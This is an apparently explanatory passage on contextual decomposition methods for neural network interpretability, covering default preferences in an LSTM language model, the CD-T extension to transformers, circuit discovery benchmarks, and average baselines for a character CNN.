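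The same test would work well on the Spanish tagger with its artificial character. At p = 1, one could penalize that character's contribution and then test the tagger on plural words with the character in front. If accuracy recovered, the score would have measured something the tagger used. The test also needs no linguist, because the target contribution is zero wherever the character occurs. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) recommends simple programmed rules of this kind to avoid labelling by hand.

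### Default answers in a language model

A network can also prefer an answer that no part of the input supports. Jumelet and colleagues looked for such default preferences in an LSTM trained on Wikipedia text to predict the next word. The LSTM had two layers of 650 units.

Their version of the rules, Generalised Contextual Decomposition (GCD), is separate from the generalized CD of Singh and colleagues. It averages over all orders and lets the user choose which cross-terms go to β. This makes it possible to calculate a β for the biases alone. Jumelet and colleagues put every word into γ and kept in β only what came from the gates' biases and the network's starting state. They then checked whether β favoured the right verb form in simple sentences:

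| Subject | Whole network | Subject's part only | Biases' part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | 100% | 73.3% | 97.3% |
| Plural | 100% | 100% | 32.7% |

The contribution from the biases favours a singular verb in almost all sentences with a singular subject and in about two thirds of sentences with a plural subject. The network therefore usually needs evidence from the subject to predict a plural verb. In sentences such as "The boys near the car greet", keeping only the subject's contribution raised accuracy from 92% to 100%, because it removed the influence of the singular "car".

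Frequency doesn't explain this default, because the plural forms of the test verbs were more than five times as common as the singular forms in the training text.

The LSTM also had a masculine default when choosing between "he" and "she". The contribution from the network's bias terms favoured "he" in every sentence tested. When both people in a sentence were unambiguously female, such as a bride, the whole network still preferred "she" in 98.8% of cases. When both had stereotypically female jobs, such as nurse, it preferred "he" in 84.6%. For this pair of pronouns, the default was also almost four times as frequent as the alternative.

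These figures depend on how the rules divide credit between words and biases. When the bias always came first, the biases' part predicted the plural verb in 7.3% of the simple plural sentences, rather than 32.7%. The singular default appears under both versions, so it is more credible than either number.

The Spanish tagger may well have a similar default for number, since *s* marks the plural and many singular words have no marker. Godin and colleagues' scores can't show this default, because their method puts the filters' biases in γ and leaves the output bias separate. In the CNN, the default can be found without decomposition by setting every embedding to zero. Each filter then outputs its bias if that is positive and zero otherwise, and the label with the highest resulting class score is the default.

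GCD's choice of cross-terms has no use in the CNN, but it could matter a good deal in the BiLSTM tagger.

### Rules for transformers

In *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers* (2024), Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues extended CD to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Transformers pass information between words through attention heads. For each position i in a text, a head calculates a weight αᵢⱼ for every position j and outputs the weighted sum of the "value" vectors at those positions.

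Their version, CD-T, splits the values and leaves the weights whole:

βᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · (β part of value j)

γᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · (γ part of value j)

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a chosen word with a value of 3 and 0.2 to another word with a value of 1. The output is 2.6, of which β gets 2.4 and γ gets 0.2. If the head gave the chosen word so much weight because of the other word, CD-T doesn't record this. Hsu and colleagues say that the weights could also be split, but that not splitting them was easier to implement and gave reliable results.

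The Ghent algorithm treats max-over-time pooling in much the same way, as if the selected window had a fixed weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0.

At a ReLU, CD-T keeps the averaging over orders that Singh and colleagues had abandoned for deep image networks.

CD-T can also score an internal component such as an attention head. It sets γ to the head's average output over many texts and β to the difference between the actual output and that average. Following β forward through the network measures how much the head affects the class scores or any later component.

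### Finding circuits

Hsu and colleagues used these scores to look for circuits, small parts of a network that account for most of its behaviour on a task. Their procedure starts at the class scores and finds the earlier heads with the largest effect on them, measured by the average absolute value of β. It then finds the heads that most affect those heads, and so on back to the input. Because it uses absolute values, it doesn't distinguish a head that supports the answer from one that opposes it.

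The first test compared CD-T with path patching on a BERT model trained to read a tumour grade from 2,907 pathology reports on prostate cancer. Path patching replaces an attention head's output with its average and reruns the network. It needs two runs per head and CD-T needs one, so each level of the circuit took 3 hours 37 minutes with path patching and 1 hour 52 minutes with CD-T.

To check the circuits, the group ablated every head outside them, replacing its output with an average, and measured how much of the correct class's score remained:

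| Circuit | Heads | Score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| CD-T | 30 | 46.0% |
| Path patching | 18 | 41.9% |
| Random | 30 | 1.26% |
| Random | 18 | 1.08% |

Both methods clearly found heads that matter, but it is less clear that CD-T found better ones, since its circuit had twelve more. The 30 heads are only 0.04% of the total when each head is counted separately at every position in a report.

Hsu and colleagues also tested CD-T on tasks whose circuits other researchers had worked out by hand. In one, GPT-2 must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The whole network succeeded in 99.2% of cases, the manual circuit in 98.9% and the CD-T circuit in 98.1%. In another task, a small transformer predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. Of the examples that the whole network got right, the CD-T circuit got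 57% right, the first manual circuit 54% and an extended manual circuit 66%.

The documentation task also illustrates a problem with using human analysis as the reference. Of the nine different heads in the CD-T circuit, eight belong to the extended manual circuit but only five to the first one. Hsu and colleagues used the first circuit as the correct answer in a separate test of how well CD-T ranked the heads, so three heads counted as mistakes even though the manual circuit worked better after researchers added them. A tagger scored against linguists' segmentations could be penalized in the same way for using the Swedish *na* as a plural cue.

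CD-T needed some adjustments to work over many layers. Typical score sizes differed between layers, so the group divided each score by its layer's average. When β and γ had opposite signs, the group set one to zero and the other to their sum, to stop errors from growing. The character CNN doesn't need this second rule, which could erase negative evidence such as that of the *í* in *país*.

### Later work on transformers

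Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, include CD-T in a software library with thirteen methods for finding circuits. It is one of six methods that they tested on several families of language models, and one of only two that don't require pairs of contrasting inputs. Such pairs are easy to write for sentences that follow a template but, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes, much harder for natural text or tasks with several steps.

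CD-T still needs an average to compare with, which reduces this advantage. For some tests, Hsu and colleagues calculated that average from altered texts, such as sentences with random names.

The library uses a gradient method by default rather than CD-T. Seth and colleagues also warn that a different way of ablating the rest of a network can reverse the ranking of methods, so the figures for BERT might differ with another kind of ablation. Their implementation of CD-T relies on approximations for newer models, including for layers that multiply two intermediate results. These products raise the same problem of assigning cross-terms that CD had with LSTM gates.

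Other methods address what CD-T leaves out. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) separately estimates how the result is affected by changes in a head's values and by changes in the quantities that determine its attention weights. *DePass* (2025) carries many parts through the network at once, such as one for each attention head, instead of only β and γ. In tests that masked parts of a Llama 2 model, it outperformed the other attribution methods tested.

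### The average as a baseline

Most of the techniques for transformers are not needed for the character CNN, whose filters feed directly into the class scores. But CD-T's use of an average in place of zero also applies to the CNN, and is the fix suggested earlier for shifted embeddings.

Applying it would mean subtracting an average character's term from each character's term and adding the average terms to the bias. Suppose an average character contributes 0.5 in the filter's first position and 0.4 in its second. The shift raises both averages by 0.5, as it does the terms of *o* and *r*.

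| | Term of *o* | Term of *r* | Bias | Output | Share of *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Shifted embeddings | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 | 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 | −1.5 + 1.9 = 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

The *r* now has the same share in both networks, instead of 0.917 in one and 1.25 in the other. But the user still has to choose what to average over. An average over all the words in a text would mostly reflect common letters such as *a* and *e*, while an average over the alphabet would give *ñ* as much weight as *a*.
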